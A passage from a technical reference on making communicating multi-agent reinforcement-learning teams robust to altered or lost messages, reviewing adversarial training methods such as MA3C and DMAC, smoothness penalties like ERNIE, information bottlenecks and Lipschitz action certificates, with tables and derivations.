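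MA3C's own method produced all the test attackers, so the table measures generalization to new attackers produced by the same method. Random noise is a different kind of attack. In the three-corridor Hallway, the MA3C team scored 0.98 under learned attack but 0.79 under noise, while the noise-trained team scored 1.00. The average over 20 attackers, some from early in training, can also hide one that defeats the team.

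MA3C also kept the highest win rate on the Roach map when the attack budget at test time ranged from half to eight times the training budget, although every method got worse as the budget grew. Yuan and colleagues report that MA3C was also more robust than the alternatives on a medium-sized Traffic Junction with agents that communicate through TarMAC, but they give this result only as a chart.

Training against a population of attackers took just over five days for the smaller Gold Panner, compared with about 30 hours against a single attacker and nine hours for ordinary training.

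### Training against lost channels

MA3C varies how messages change. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DMAC, which trains teams to cope when messages do not arrive. DMAC applies to systems that learn which agents should talk to each other. In one such system, T2MAC, the researchers found that 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication, which makes the team vulnerable if those channels fail.

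DMAC's attacker consists of masking agents, one for each pair of agents in the team. A team of $n$ has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the nine-unit StarCraft team in the experiments faces 36 masking agents. At each step, a masking agent takes in what its two agents observe, together with a summary of their neighbours in which nearer ones count for more. It then leaves the channel open or closes it in both directions. The masking agents learn together, with the reward

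$$\hat r = \frac{1}{\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,(w_1 R_t + w_2 M_t) + \xi},$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward, $M_t$ is the number of closed channels, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, and the small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. The attacker does better when the team earns less, but each closed channel costs it something, so it has to find the channels that matter most. The reciprocal is a risky choice where the team's rewards can be negative, as with the time penalty in Traffic Junction. If the sum falls from just above zero to just below, the attacker's reward jumps from very large to very negative, even though the team has done worse.

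Once the attacker has learned, Ma and colleagues retrain the communication policy while the attacker closes channels, so the agents have to find other routes for their information. Ma and colleagues then test with altered messages instead of missing ones. One attacker learns its messages with reinforcement learning, and the other sends random messages within the valid range. The table gives percentage win rates for T2MAC, which won 81.2% of its StarCraft games without an attack.

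| Attack and defence | StarCraft | Cooperative navigation | Traffic Junction | Predator–prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no defence | 27.8 | 30.1 | 45.8 | 37.9 |
| Learned, ℜ-MACRL filter | 33.2 | 39.8 | 47.4 | 38.2 |
| Learned, DMAC | 60.4 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 66.3 |
| Random, no defence | 32.1 | 37.7 | 43.6 | 39.1 |
| Random, DMAC | 69.9 | 70.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |

DMAC also raised the win rates of a second system, I2C, by about 30 to 36 points under the learned attack. These are large gains against a kind of attack that the team had not faced in training, and DMAC achieved them with one adversary rather than a population. However, the tables have no error bars, and the learned attacker in Traffic Junction was not the strongest possible, since random messages hurt the undefended team more than learned ones did.

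Communication did become more even in StarCraft. The standard deviation of use across T2MAC's channels fell from 14.0 to 9.0, while average use hardly changed (28.6 to 28.4). A short calculation made for this reference shows which attacks this should weaken. Suppose a change of one unit on channel $k$ moves the receiver's decision by $w_k$, and the attacker may change a channel by up to ε. An attacker with one channel moves the decision by at most $\varepsilon \max_k w_k$, and an attacker with all of them by at most $\varepsilon \sum_k w_k$. If the weights go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to a third each, the single-channel attacker's maximum effect falls from 0.7ε to 0.33ε, while the other attacker's stays at ε. Spreading communication should therefore help when an attacker controls a few channels, but it does not protect against small changes on every channel, which is the threat MA3C trains for.

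### Attacks on observations and actions

More recent work asks whether robustness carries over between different kinds of attack, but in teams whose messages nobody alters. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, perturb observations and actions. Their attacker splits the team into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and tries to cut the influence of one on the other. It measures influence by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

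$$\mathcal{I}(o_{t+1}^{G_1}, a_t^{G_1}; a_t^{G_2} \mid \tau_t) = \mathcal{I}(o_{t+1}^{G_1}; a_t^{G_2} \mid a_t^{G_1}, \tau_t) + \mathcal{I}(a_t^{G_1}; a_t^{G_2} \mid \tau_t).$$

The first term on the right measures how much the actions of $G_2$ affect what $G_1$ sees next. The attacker reduces it by zeroing the parts of the observations that carry the most information about the other group. The second term measures how closely the two groups coordinate their actions. The attacker reduces it by sometimes replacing the actions of $G_1$ with those least related to what $G_2$ is doing, which in StarCraft often means retreating. Training draws new groups for every episode and makes the action attack more frequent once the team wins at least 80% of the time.

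Lee and colleagues compared this training with several alternatives, including training against a diverse population of action attackers that evolves much like MA3C's. The table gives percentage win rates on a StarCraft map with five units per side. The value-lowering attack forces actions with low Q-values, and the Wolfpack attack overrides the actions of one unit and then of those that respond to it.

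| Trained against | Gradient attack on observations | Value-lowering actions | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.3 | 53.8 | 39.2 | 3.1 |
| Gradient attack on observations | 95.7 | 62.5 | 61.4 | 6.2 |
| Learned observation attacker | 89.7 | 54.2 | 53.1 | 9.4 |
| Evolved population of action attackers | 76.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 | 13.3 |
| Wolfpack | 86.7 | 87.5 | 92.7 | 13.5 |
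| Interaction-breaking | 89.8 | 89.8 | 83.4 | 78.7 |

The population-trained team won 83.3% of its games against the kind of attack it had trained on and 13.3% against interaction-breaking. Training on varied attacks from one family did not prepare it for another. The team trained on interaction-breaking did well in every column, although specialists did better against the gradient and Wolfpack attacks.

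The collapse in the last column is partly due to the severity of the attack. The settings for this map imply that the attacker overrides one of the five units at every step and hides 32 of the 80 numbers that unit observes. An attacker that can only alter messages has no such control, so the collapse does not predict what would happen to a team trained with MA3C.

The finding most likely to carry over to messages is that removing information during training can make a team more robust. When Lee and colleagues disabled one ally on a map with eight units per side, the team trained with zeroed observations won 88.4% of its games. The team trained with Gaussian noise in the same positions won 78.1%, and the team trained with gradient perturbations won 38.5%. The test favours zeroing because a missing ally resembles a hidden one, but the result agrees with DMAC's, where training with missing information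 also helped against false information.

ATSA, the randomized attacker from Zhou and colleagues, perturbs only observations. One part selects which actions to push the agents towards, to lower the team's reward while keeping its own choices as random as possible. This randomness spreads the attacks over many harmful options. The other part computes the observation changes that will produce those actions. Zhou and colleagues report that the method withstands diverse observation perturbations in StarCraft II and simulated driving, and outperforms earlier methods. The design would transfer easily to messages, but they did not test this.

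Training against a single random attacker takes less computation than training against a population, but the wind example suggests that if the attacker chooses afresh at every step, its pushes may partly cancel, and the team may never face one deception that lasts a whole episode. MA3C avoids this by keeping the same attacker for the episode. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (2026) instead treats the attacker's goal as unknown, with a continuous range of possibilities. To make the problem solvable, it groups attackers by how well they perform against a reference team, whereas MA3C compares attackers by the behaviour they cause.

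## How can a receiver be made less sensitive to small changes in its messages?

A receiver can be made less sensitive by adding a term to the training loss that grows when a small change in the incoming messages changes its decision. This is a more direct defence than training against attackers, which protects a team best when the real attack resembles the ones the team trained on. The encoder must also keep messages that call for different actions far enough apart, because otherwise the receiver cannot respond to them gradually.

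### The smoothness penalty

Let $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau,m)$ be the probabilities with which a receiver chooses its actions, given its history $\tau$ and its incoming messages $m$. The smoothness penalty is the largest change in those probabilities that a perturbation within the budget can cause:

$$R(\tau,m;\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau,m),\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau,m+\delta)\big).$$

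$D$ is a measure of difference, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A receiver that compares action values can use the squared change in those values instead. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau,m;\theta)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For each message in a batch, a few steps of gradient ascent find an approximately worst $\delta$, and one step of gradient descent then updates $\theta$.

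Suppose the car in the invented junction example now chooses at random and stops with probability $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, where $\ell$ is the lead of stopping over going. The message as sent gives $\ell=0.5$, so the car stops with probability 0.62. The worst shift of 0.1 in each number lowers $\ell$ to $-0.2$ and the probability to 0.45. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is 0.060.

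Adversarial training changes the data, because agents act on altered messages and learn from the rewards that follow. With a smoothness penalty, the agents act on the messages as sent, and $\delta$ appears only in the loss. No attacker has to be trained, but the penalty does not depend on the consequences of a changed action. A change that does not reduce the team's reward adds as much to the loss as one that causes a collision, and Standen and colleagues' attacks on a traffic junction showed how much the effects of such changes can differ. The team also never visits the situations that wrong actions lead to, so it gets no practice in recovering from them.

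### The gradient form

When ε is small, a first-order expansion can replace the search for $\delta$. (The derivation is standard calculus, applied to messages for this reference.) Let $f$ be an output of the receiver, such as an action value. Then $f(m+\delta)-f(m)\approx\delta\cdot\nabla_m f$, and the worst $\delta$ moves every number by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big(f(m+\delta)-f(m)\big)^2\approx\varepsilon^2\,\|\nabla_m f\|_1^2,$$

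where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values. A smoothness penalty of weight $\lambda$ therefore acts like a gradient-norm penalty of weight $\lambda\varepsilon^2$. With two actions, the KL version becomes $\tfrac12 p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2\|\nabla_m\ell\|_1^2$, where $p$ is the probability of stopping. For the junction this gives 0.058, close to the exact 0.060.

Averaging over random shifts instead of taking the worst one gives $\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\|\nabla_m f\|_2^2$ for uniform noise, so a penalty on random changes does discourage steep slopes. Training on noisy messages with a squared-error loss includes the same term, because only the first-order effects of upward and downward shifts cancel. But for a message of 1,000 equally weighted numbers, this term is 3,000 times smaller than the worst-case one.

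The gradient form describes the receiver only at the message itself, so it can be misleading. For example, multiplying both of the car's action values by ten makes the lead 5. The worst shift then takes the lead to −2, and the probability of stopping falls from 0.993 to 0.12. The true KL divergence is 2.07, but the gradient form gives only 0.16, because a nearly certain policy barely changes with small shifts around the original message.

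This weakness also appears in experiments with single robots. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) tested a pure gradient penalty as one of their baselines. With one of their two learning algorithms, the policy trained with this penalty on a double pendulum still jittered under observation noise. They attribute the jitter to the tiny region that the penalty covers.

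A better search for the worst case is not always enough either. In *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to prepare for the worst nearby state, as judged by a critic, the network that estimates future reward. On the four-legged Ant with a fairly large budget, finding that state from the gradient gave an average reward of 1667 in the unchanged environment, while using ten steps of projected gradient descent gave 469. Adding a gradient penalty on the critic to the second method raised the reward to 6942, above the 6340 of ordinary PPO. The training was meant to guard against changes in mass and friction, so this is only indirect evidence about messages.

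### From attacked observations to teams

The penalty was originally a defence for single agents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, derived it from a bound on how much return an attacker can take away. If $V_\pi$ is the expected return without an attack and $\tilde V_\pi$ the return under the worst one, then

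$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

with $\alpha=2\big[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big]\max|R|$. The set $B(s)$ holds the observations that the attacker may substitute for $s$, and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the most by which two distributions can differ in the probability of any set of actions. Because this distance is hard to compute for many distributions, Zhang and colleagues penalize the KL divergence, which limits it through $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. In the junction example the distance is 0.172 and the limit 0.173.

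In a three-state example from the same paper, the policy that is best without an attack earns no reward once an adversary swaps its observations, while a policy that acts at random still earns some because it ignores its observations. A receiver with zero penalty likewise ignores its messages, and only the reward term in the loss trains it to use them.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the simplest form of adversarial training, adding attacked observations to the training data, made learning unstable in most environments or did little against strong attacks. The penalty can greatly improve even good adversarial training, as it did for the Ant robot when they combined it with their later alternating method.

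Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, developed much the same penalty, mainly to reduce the data needed for learning. They reasoned that similar states in physical environments usually call for similar actions, so it is sensible to start the search with smooth policies. For stochastic policies, they averaged the KL divergences in both directions. For deterministic policies, they penalized the squared change in either the action or the critic's estimate.

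### ERNIE

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, extended the penalty to teams. Their method, ERNIE, adds one penalty for each agent's observation $o_n$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(\pi_{\theta_n}(o_n+\delta),\,\pi_{\theta_n}(o_n)\big)\Big].$$

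Training on this objective in the obvious way was sometimes quite unstable. An ordinary update holds $\delta$ fixed while it changes the network, but the worst $\delta$ depends on the network and may be somewhere else after the update. In a team, all the other agents are changing too. Bukharin and colleagues therefore treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's response into account. The perturbation is the result of $K$ steps of gradient ascent,

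$$\delta^{k+1}=\delta^k+\eta\,\nabla_\delta D\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta^k),\,\pi_\theta(o)\big),$$

and the update to the network differentiates through those steps:

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial R}{\partial\delta^K}\,\frac{d\delta^K}{d\theta}.$$

The second term accounts for how the perturbation changes when the network changes. Finite differences approximate this term with two backward passes. In a navigation task with three agents, 50 training episodes took 1.83 seconds with ERNIE and 1.13 seconds without it.

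Two theorems support the method. Both concern the Lipschitz constant of a policy, the largest ratio of output change to input change that it allows. The first applies to smooth environments, where a small change in the state changes the reward by at most $L_r$ times its size and the transition probabilities by at most $L_P$ times its size. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then for any tolerance $\kappa>0$ there is a policy $\pi$ with

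$$V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)\le\frac{2\kappa}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{and Lipschitz constant at most}\quad\frac{|\mathcal{A}|\ln|\mathcal{A}|\,L_Q}{\kappa},$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable return, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $L_Q=L_r+\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$. The policy is a softmax of the optimal action values, which chooses better actions more often but never switches abruptly. Coming closer to the optimum requires a sharper softmax and so a larger constant. The printed proof has a gap, because at the sharpness it uses, it limits the total probability of clearly worse actions to 1, not to $\kappa$. The theorem still holds, since a softmax of sharpness $\beta$ falls short of the best action value by at most $\ln|\mathcal{A}|/\beta$ on average.

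The second theorem needs no smooth environment. If a policy has Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$ and every observation changes by at most ε, then

$$\big|V^\pi(s)-V^{\tilde\pi}(s)\big|\le\frac{2L_\pi\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the same policy acting on the altered observations. At each step, the attack shifts the action probabilities by at most $L_\pi\varepsilon$ in total. The shifts add up, so after $t$ steps the probabilities of being in each state have moved by at most $tL_\pi\varepsilon$, and summing over discounted time gives the square in the denominator.

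Together, the theorems describe the trade-off that $\lambda$ has to settle. (This combination is a derivation made for this reference.) Write $C=|\mathcal{A}|\ln|\mathcal{A}|\,L_Q$. The softmax policy's total loss, from smoothing and from the attack, is at most

$$\frac{2\kappa}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2C\varepsilon}{\kappa(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which is smallest at $\kappa=\sqrt{C\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)}$, where it equals $4\sqrt{C\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^3}$. A larger budget therefore calls for a smoother policy, and the guaranteed loss grows with the square root of the budget.

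The theorems give a reason to look for smooth policies, but in practice their bounds are too loose to predict how well those policies will perform. With $\gamma=0.99$, no two returns can differ by more than 200, while the second theorem allows a loss of $20{,}000\,L_\pi\varepsilon$. That bound is informative only when $L_\pi\varepsilon$ is below 0.01, but the junction car's action probabilities shift by 0.34 in total. Bukharin and colleagues remark that their theory applies unchanged to teams if $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of joint actions. But nine agents with five actions each have nearly two million joint actions, which makes the constant in the first theorem about 3.5 million times larger than for one agent.

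Bukharin and colleagues tested ERNIE on a two-by-two grid of traffic lights, with one agent controlling each crossing. They trained the agents in unchanged traffic, then added Gaussian noise to the observations or changed the cars' speed. The table gives average rewards over five runs with COMA, an algorithm that evaluates each agent's action by comparing it with the alternatives. Standard deviations are between 3 and 9.

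| Training | No change | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1.0 | Cars at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −94.0 | −108.1 | −113.2 | −108.5 |
| ERNIE without the Stackelberg form | −83.1 | −84.7 | −101.4 | −91.7 |
| ERNIE | −78.4 | −86.4 | −102.5 | −91.7 |

ERNIE beats ordinary training in every column, but much of its advantage exists without noise. Its lead is 15.6 with no change, 21.7 with mild noise and only 10.8 with strong noise. Strong noise lowers its reward by 24, compared with 19 for ordinary training. The penalty seems to have helped the agents learn, as Shen and colleagues intended, at least as much as it made them robust. The Stackelberg form helped in unchanged traffic and made no clear difference elsewhere.

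In another test, copies of the four trained agents controlled larger grids. With QCOMBO, an algorithm based on action values, ERNIE raised the reward from −320.7 to −152.6 on a six-by-six grid. With COMA, it lowered the reward slightly, from −330.6 to −337.3, although the paper's text describes this as an improvement.

For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues also trained agents with a Gaussian $\delta$ in place of the worst-case one. These agents performed well under Gaussian noise but poorly when car speeds changed. The Gaussian $\delta$ had a fixed standard deviation of 1 and no limit on its size, so it differed from the worst-case $\delta$ in size as well as direction. The penalty prepares agents for worst-case perturbations of their observations, but none of the traffic tests used such perturbations.

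### Global or local smoothing

A smoothness penalty can be global, which holds the receiver to one Lipschitz constant across all inputs, or local, which limits changes in its output only around the inputs it receives.

Suppose a message is a single number, where 0 means the road is clear and 1 means a car is coming, and it can be altered by at most ε = 0.1. A global Lipschitz constant of 0.5 would let the probability of stopping rise by at most 0.5 between the two messages, so the receiver could not go from never stopping at 0 to always stopping at 1. A local penalty lets the receiver keep this probability constant within 0.1 of each message and change it in between, where no altered message can fall. Kwak and Hwang (2026) argue more generally in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* that no single constant suits every part of the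 input space, so a global constraint can rule out the best policy.

Measurements on simulated robots show that local smoothing is not always better. The study compared CAPS, L2C2, and its own method, ASAP. CAPS smooths over the same Gaussian range around every state, while L2C2 adapts the range to how far the state moves in one step. ASAP compares the robot's action with the action expected from its previous state. The roughness score rises with the amount of rapid back-and-forth movement.

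| Method | Hopper return | Hopper roughness | Walker return | Walker roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 2902 | 1.71 | 2654 | 1.76 |
| CAPS (global) | 2362 | 0.28 | 2179 | 0.57 |
| L2C2 (local) | 2345 | 1.34 | 2014 | 1.69 |
| ASAP (local) | 2691 | 0.18 | 3128 | 0.35 |

L2C2 lost as much return as the global method but smoothed far less. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the region, because the returns have standard deviations of around 1000, and CAPS and ASAP also penalize changes between successive actions. It also measures roughness, which is not the same as vulnerability to attack.

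Kobayashi and Yamanaka found three faults in L2C2, and all of them could affect a penalty on messages. First, L2C2 gives more weight to smaller perturbations but measures their size by the largest coordinate. When a perturbation has many random coordinates, at least one is nearly always close to the limit, so almost every sample counts as distant and gets little weight. Second, the function it uses to measure how much two policies differ levels off when they differ greatly, which leaves no gradient where smoothing is needed most. Third, it averages the penalty over a batch, so a few sharp boundaries can remain among many smooth points.

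The third fault matters most for security, since a sharp boundary is what an attacker looks for. Kobayashi and Yamanaka replace the average with

$$T\ln\sum_i e^{x_i/T},$$

where $x_i$ is the penalty on sample $i$ and $T$ is the batch average. If three samples have a penalty of 0.1 and one has 0.9, the last gets 83% of the weight in the update and not the usual 25%. With all three repairs, policies were smoother in every combination of three tasks and two algorithms, and earned a higher return in all but one. Making a single repair to the original method did not help significantly.

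The right amount of smoothing also depends on the task. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the best penalty weight was 20 times larger for bounding than for trotting. But at the largest changes in mass and friction, training with the best overall weight for bounding produced a reward of only 3.1, compared with 9.0 for ordinary training. Too strong a penalty can also reduce reward under normal conditions, as Kobayashi and Yamanaka found in the Ant task.

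A defence has to make the receiver smooth over the whole region set by the threat model, which is every message within ε of one that the encoder sends. This includes messages that no encoder would produce, because an attacker can send them. Kwak and Hwang criticize earlier methods for smoothing over artificial states that the robot would never meet, but their objection is fair only when the aim is to stop a robot from jittering.

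### What changes when the input is a message

None of these papers, which date from 2020 to 2026, penalizes only a receiver's sensitivity to its messages. ERNIE, by Bukharin and colleagues, perturbs an agent's whole observation. On one test task, which involves communication, it did at least as well as ordinary training at every noise level, but Bukharin and colleagues do not separate noise in the messages from other noise.

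The penalty is easy to restrict to messages. Chen and colleagues use a mask to exclude a robot's commands and previous actions from the search for the worst state, because an attacker could not realistically alter them. The same mask can exclude the receiver's own observation, so the receiver may still react sharply to what it sees. If the receiver has memory, however, an altered message can keep influencing later decisions, and a penalty that perturbs one time step at a time does not capture the accumulated effect.

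ERNIE's theory is harder to transfer to learned messages. Its first theorem assumes that nearby states have similar rewards and lead to similar futures, which is often true of positions and speeds. But the meaning of a learned message depends entirely on the code. If the encoder sends 0.45 for a clear road and 0.55 for an approaching car, a receiver that uses the message well has to change its action within a distance of 0.1. Smoothing the receiver will then make it ignore the warning. If a perturbation can move each number in a message by up to ε, two messages are sure to remain distinguishable only if at least one number differs by more than 2ε, because both messages can move towards each other.

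### Why message size has to be fixed

An encoder can satisfy that condition by sending larger numbers, as it did when it doubled the car's messages in the junction example. In general, if an encoder $F$ becomes $cF$ and a receiver $G(m)$ becomes $G(m/c)$, then

$$G\big((cF+\delta)/c\big)=G(F+\delta/c),$$

so a budget of ε does no more than a budget of ε/$c$ did before. With $c=10$, the attack is ten times weaker and a squared penalty is 100 times smaller, but the team makes exactly the same decisions when nobody attacks. Training can follow this route to an excellent robustness score that means nothing on a channel with a limit on message size.

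Developers can keep the encoder from inflating its messages by limiting each number to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, or by rescaling every message to the same length before it enters the channel. With a fixed range, the encoder has to gain robustness by spacing its messages well within that range. Developers can also set ε as a fraction of the typical message size. Blocking the penalty's gradient from reaching the encoder also removes the incentive to inflate messages, but it stops the penalty from teaching the encoder to separate them.

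### Training the encoder with noise and an information bottleneck

Adding noise to the channel during training encourages an encoder to spread its messages out. Suppose the encoder sends $+a$ or $-a$ for two meanings and the channel adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The receiver mistakes one for the other 16% of the time if $a=\sigma$, but only 0.13% of the time if $a=3\sigma$, so the encoder earns more reward by moving the messages apart. At $a=3\sigma$, an attacker has to shift a message by $3\sigma$ to make the receiver confuse the two.

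Longer messages weaken this protection. If the encoder repeats the same value in 100 numbers, the receiver can average away most of the noise, and $a=0.3\sigma$ is enough for the same error rate, so the attacker has to move each number by only $0.3\sigma$. This pattern fits Yuan and colleagues' noise-trained teams, which coped well with noise but poorly with learned attacks.

An information bottleneck uses noise to make the team economical about what it communicates. In 2024, Ding, Du and colleagues applied the idea in *Learning Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Communication via Graph Information Bottleneck*. Their method, MAGI, treats agents as points in a graph and channels as the links between them. Each agent combines its neighbours' features into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, draws a sample from it, and uses the sample together with its own history to estimate action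 values. If there are several rounds of communication, the samples are what the agents pass on in the next round. Training minimizes

$$-I(Y;M)+\beta\,I(D;M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $M$ is the sampled message, $Y$ is the agents' actions and $D$ is the features and links that the message came from. The first term keeps what is useful for choosing actions, and the second discards the rest. Because neither quantity can be computed directly, Ding and colleagues optimize bounds on them and add the result to the usual reinforcement-learning loss with a weight of 0.1.

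A bottleneck removes irrelevant details that an attacker might exploit, but unlike a smoothness penalty, it doesn't limit how sharply the receiver responds to what remains. It also doesn't necessarily limit message size. The second term compares each message's distribution with a reference distribution. If the reference were fixed, large messages would increase this term, but MAGI learns its reference, so the messages, their noise and the reference can all grow tenfold without increasing it.

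Ding and colleagues avoided this problem in their main tests by scaling the Gaussian noise to the features, up to 1.5 times the average of the agents' largest feature values. They used gradients to choose which links to alter. The table gives percentage win rates under attack on five StarCraft maps.

| Map | Without the bottleneck | With the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 60.1 | 82.9 |
| MMM3 | 42.8 | 57.8 |
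| 8m vs 9m | 68.1 | 92.6 |
| 1o2r vs 4r | 71.2 | 86.0 |
| 2c3s5z | 69.4 | 93.0 |

The bottleneck adds between 15 and 24 points. On MMM3, Ding and colleagues also tried an attack that uses gradients to alter both features and links. Under this attack, MAGI won 67.3% of its games and TarMAC won 39.2%. This comparison is less informative than the one in the table, because MAGI also combines the agents' action values differently. MAGI's win rate on MMM3 under noise and altered links is 57.8% in one comparison and 71.3% in another, and Ding and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also do not report how often the version without the bottleneck wins when there is no attack, so some of the bottleneck's gain may come from better coordination rather than robustness.

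## What can a Lipschitz bound guarantee about a message's influence?

A Lipschitz bound can guarantee that an agent chooses the same action for every message change up to a certain size. A smoothness penalty gives no such proof, because it only lowers the receiver's sensitivity around the messages that came up in training. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, and it is only as good as the bound on the receiver's network. (The derivations below are elementary and, unless they name a source, made for this reference.)

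### The action certificate

Let $Q(m,a)$ be the value that a receiver assigns to action $a$ after messages $m$, with its own observation held fixed. Suppose every action value has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, so that

$$|Q(m+\delta,a)-Q(m,a)|\le L\|\delta\|.$$

Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest value, and let $g$ be the gap between its value and the second-best. A perturbation of size ε lowers the value of $a^*$ by at most $L\varepsilon$ and raises any other value by at most $L\varepsilon$. For every other action $a$, therefore,

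$$Q(m+\delta,a^*)-Q(m+\delta,a)\ge g-2L\varepsilon.$$

While $2L\varepsilon$ is smaller than $g$, the receiver keeps choosing $a^*$. The largest perturbation that this certificate covers has size $g/(2L)$.

In the invented junction example, $Q(\text{stop})=1-m_1+2m_2$ and $Q(\text{go})=1.7+2m_1-2m_2$. Summing the absolute weights gives constants of 3 and 4 in the maximum norm, so $L=4$. The gap between the two values is 0.5, and the certificate covers shifts of up to 0.0625. The true threshold is 0.5/7, or about 0.071, so the certificate is only slightly conservative here.

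Bounding each action value separately weakens the certificate even more when a message moves all the values together. If the message also contained information about the road ahead, both values might gain $5m_1$. This would not change the car's choice after any message, but it would raise the constants to 6 and 9 and shrink the certificate to 0.028. Bounding the lead of one action over another avoids this because the common term cancels, leaving the lead's constant at 7.

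The receiver sees only the altered message, but it can still use the certificate because the original is within $\varepsilon$ of the message it received. If the gap at the received message exceeds $2L\varepsilon$, the original would have led to the same action. If the gap is smaller, the attack may have changed the action, and the receiver could fall back on its own observation.

A small $L$ proves nothing without the gap. Dividing all the action values by ten makes both ten times smaller and leaves the certificate as it was. What limits the certificate is the distance between messages. Take two messages a distance $D$ apart that call for different actions, with gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$. Between them the lead has to change by $g_1+g_2$, and it can change by at most $2LD$, so the two certified sizes satisfy

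$$\frac{g_1}{2L}+\frac{g_2}{2L}\le D.$$

The messages (0.4, 0.6) for an approaching car and (0.6, 0.4) for a clear road are 0.2 apart. A receiver that relies only on these messages cannot have certificates above 0.1 for both, however its developers train it.

### How the constant builds up through layers

For a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, the constant in the maximum norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights, written $\|W\|_\infty$. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. Passing a change through $K$ layers multiplies the constants:

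$$L\le\|W_K\|_\infty\cdots\|W_2\|_\infty\|W_1\|_\infty.$$

This product is easy to compute but often far too large. A layer that turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2)$ has a constant of 2. Two such layers in a row give $(2x_1,2x_2)$, which also has a constant of 2, although the product is 4. With ten layers, the true constant is 32 and the product is 1,024. The product equals the true constant only when the change that one layer amplifies most comes out as a change that the next layer also amplifies most. Here, the first layer turns a shift of (ε, ε) into (2ε, 0), and the second turns that into (2ε, 2ε), so the largest change stays at 2ε instead of doubling to 4ε.

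In this example, the product would be exact if distances were Euclidean. But a shift of ε in each of $d$ numbers has a Euclidean length of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so converting to Euclidean distance can loosen the bound by a factor of about 32 for a message of 1,000 numbers.

A loose bound can restrict the receiver too much when developers build the limit into the network, for instance by rescaling any layer whose constant exceeds 1. In the ten-layer example, rescaling reduces the product of the layer constants to 1 and the true constant to 1/32. The receiver then reacts to its messages 32 times more weakly than the certificate requires, and it may be unable to represent the action values the task requires.

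### Averaging, summing and attention

The receiver has to combine the messages before these layers, and how it combines them determines how an attacker's influence changes with team size. The table shows how far the combined message can move if the receiver gets $n$ messages, each made up of numbers between −1 and 1.

| Combination | Every message shifts by up to ε | Attacker replaces $C$ messages |
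|---|---|---|
| Average | ε | $2C/n$ |
| Sum | $n\varepsilon$ | $2C$ |
| Attention | can be many times ε, at most 2 | nearly 2, even with $C=1$ |

Averaging the messages keeps the Lipschitz constant the same at any team size, and each sender's influence shrinks as the team grows. Summing them leaves each sender with its full influence, so an attacker who can reach every channel gains more influence with each new teammate.

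Attention computes a weighted average whose weights depend on the messages. In a simple version, each message carries a value and a score, and the receiver multiplies the scores by a factor $\beta$ and converts them into weights with a softmax. Let $\beta=10$, and let two messages have values of 1 and −1 and equal scores, so that the output is 0. If an attacker raises the first message's score by 0.1 and lowers the second's by 0.1, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12 and the output rises to 0.76. With a plain average, changing each value by up to 0.1 would move the output by at most 0.1.

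With values between −1 and 1, this mechanism has a constant of $1+\beta$, or 11. If the channel does not limit the values, no finite constant exists, because a given change in the scores moves the output in proportion to the size of the values. Replacing a message is even worse: if seven honest messages have a score of 0 and an attacker sends one with a score of 1, the attacker's message gets 99.97% of the weight.

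### Eight messages in a bounded range

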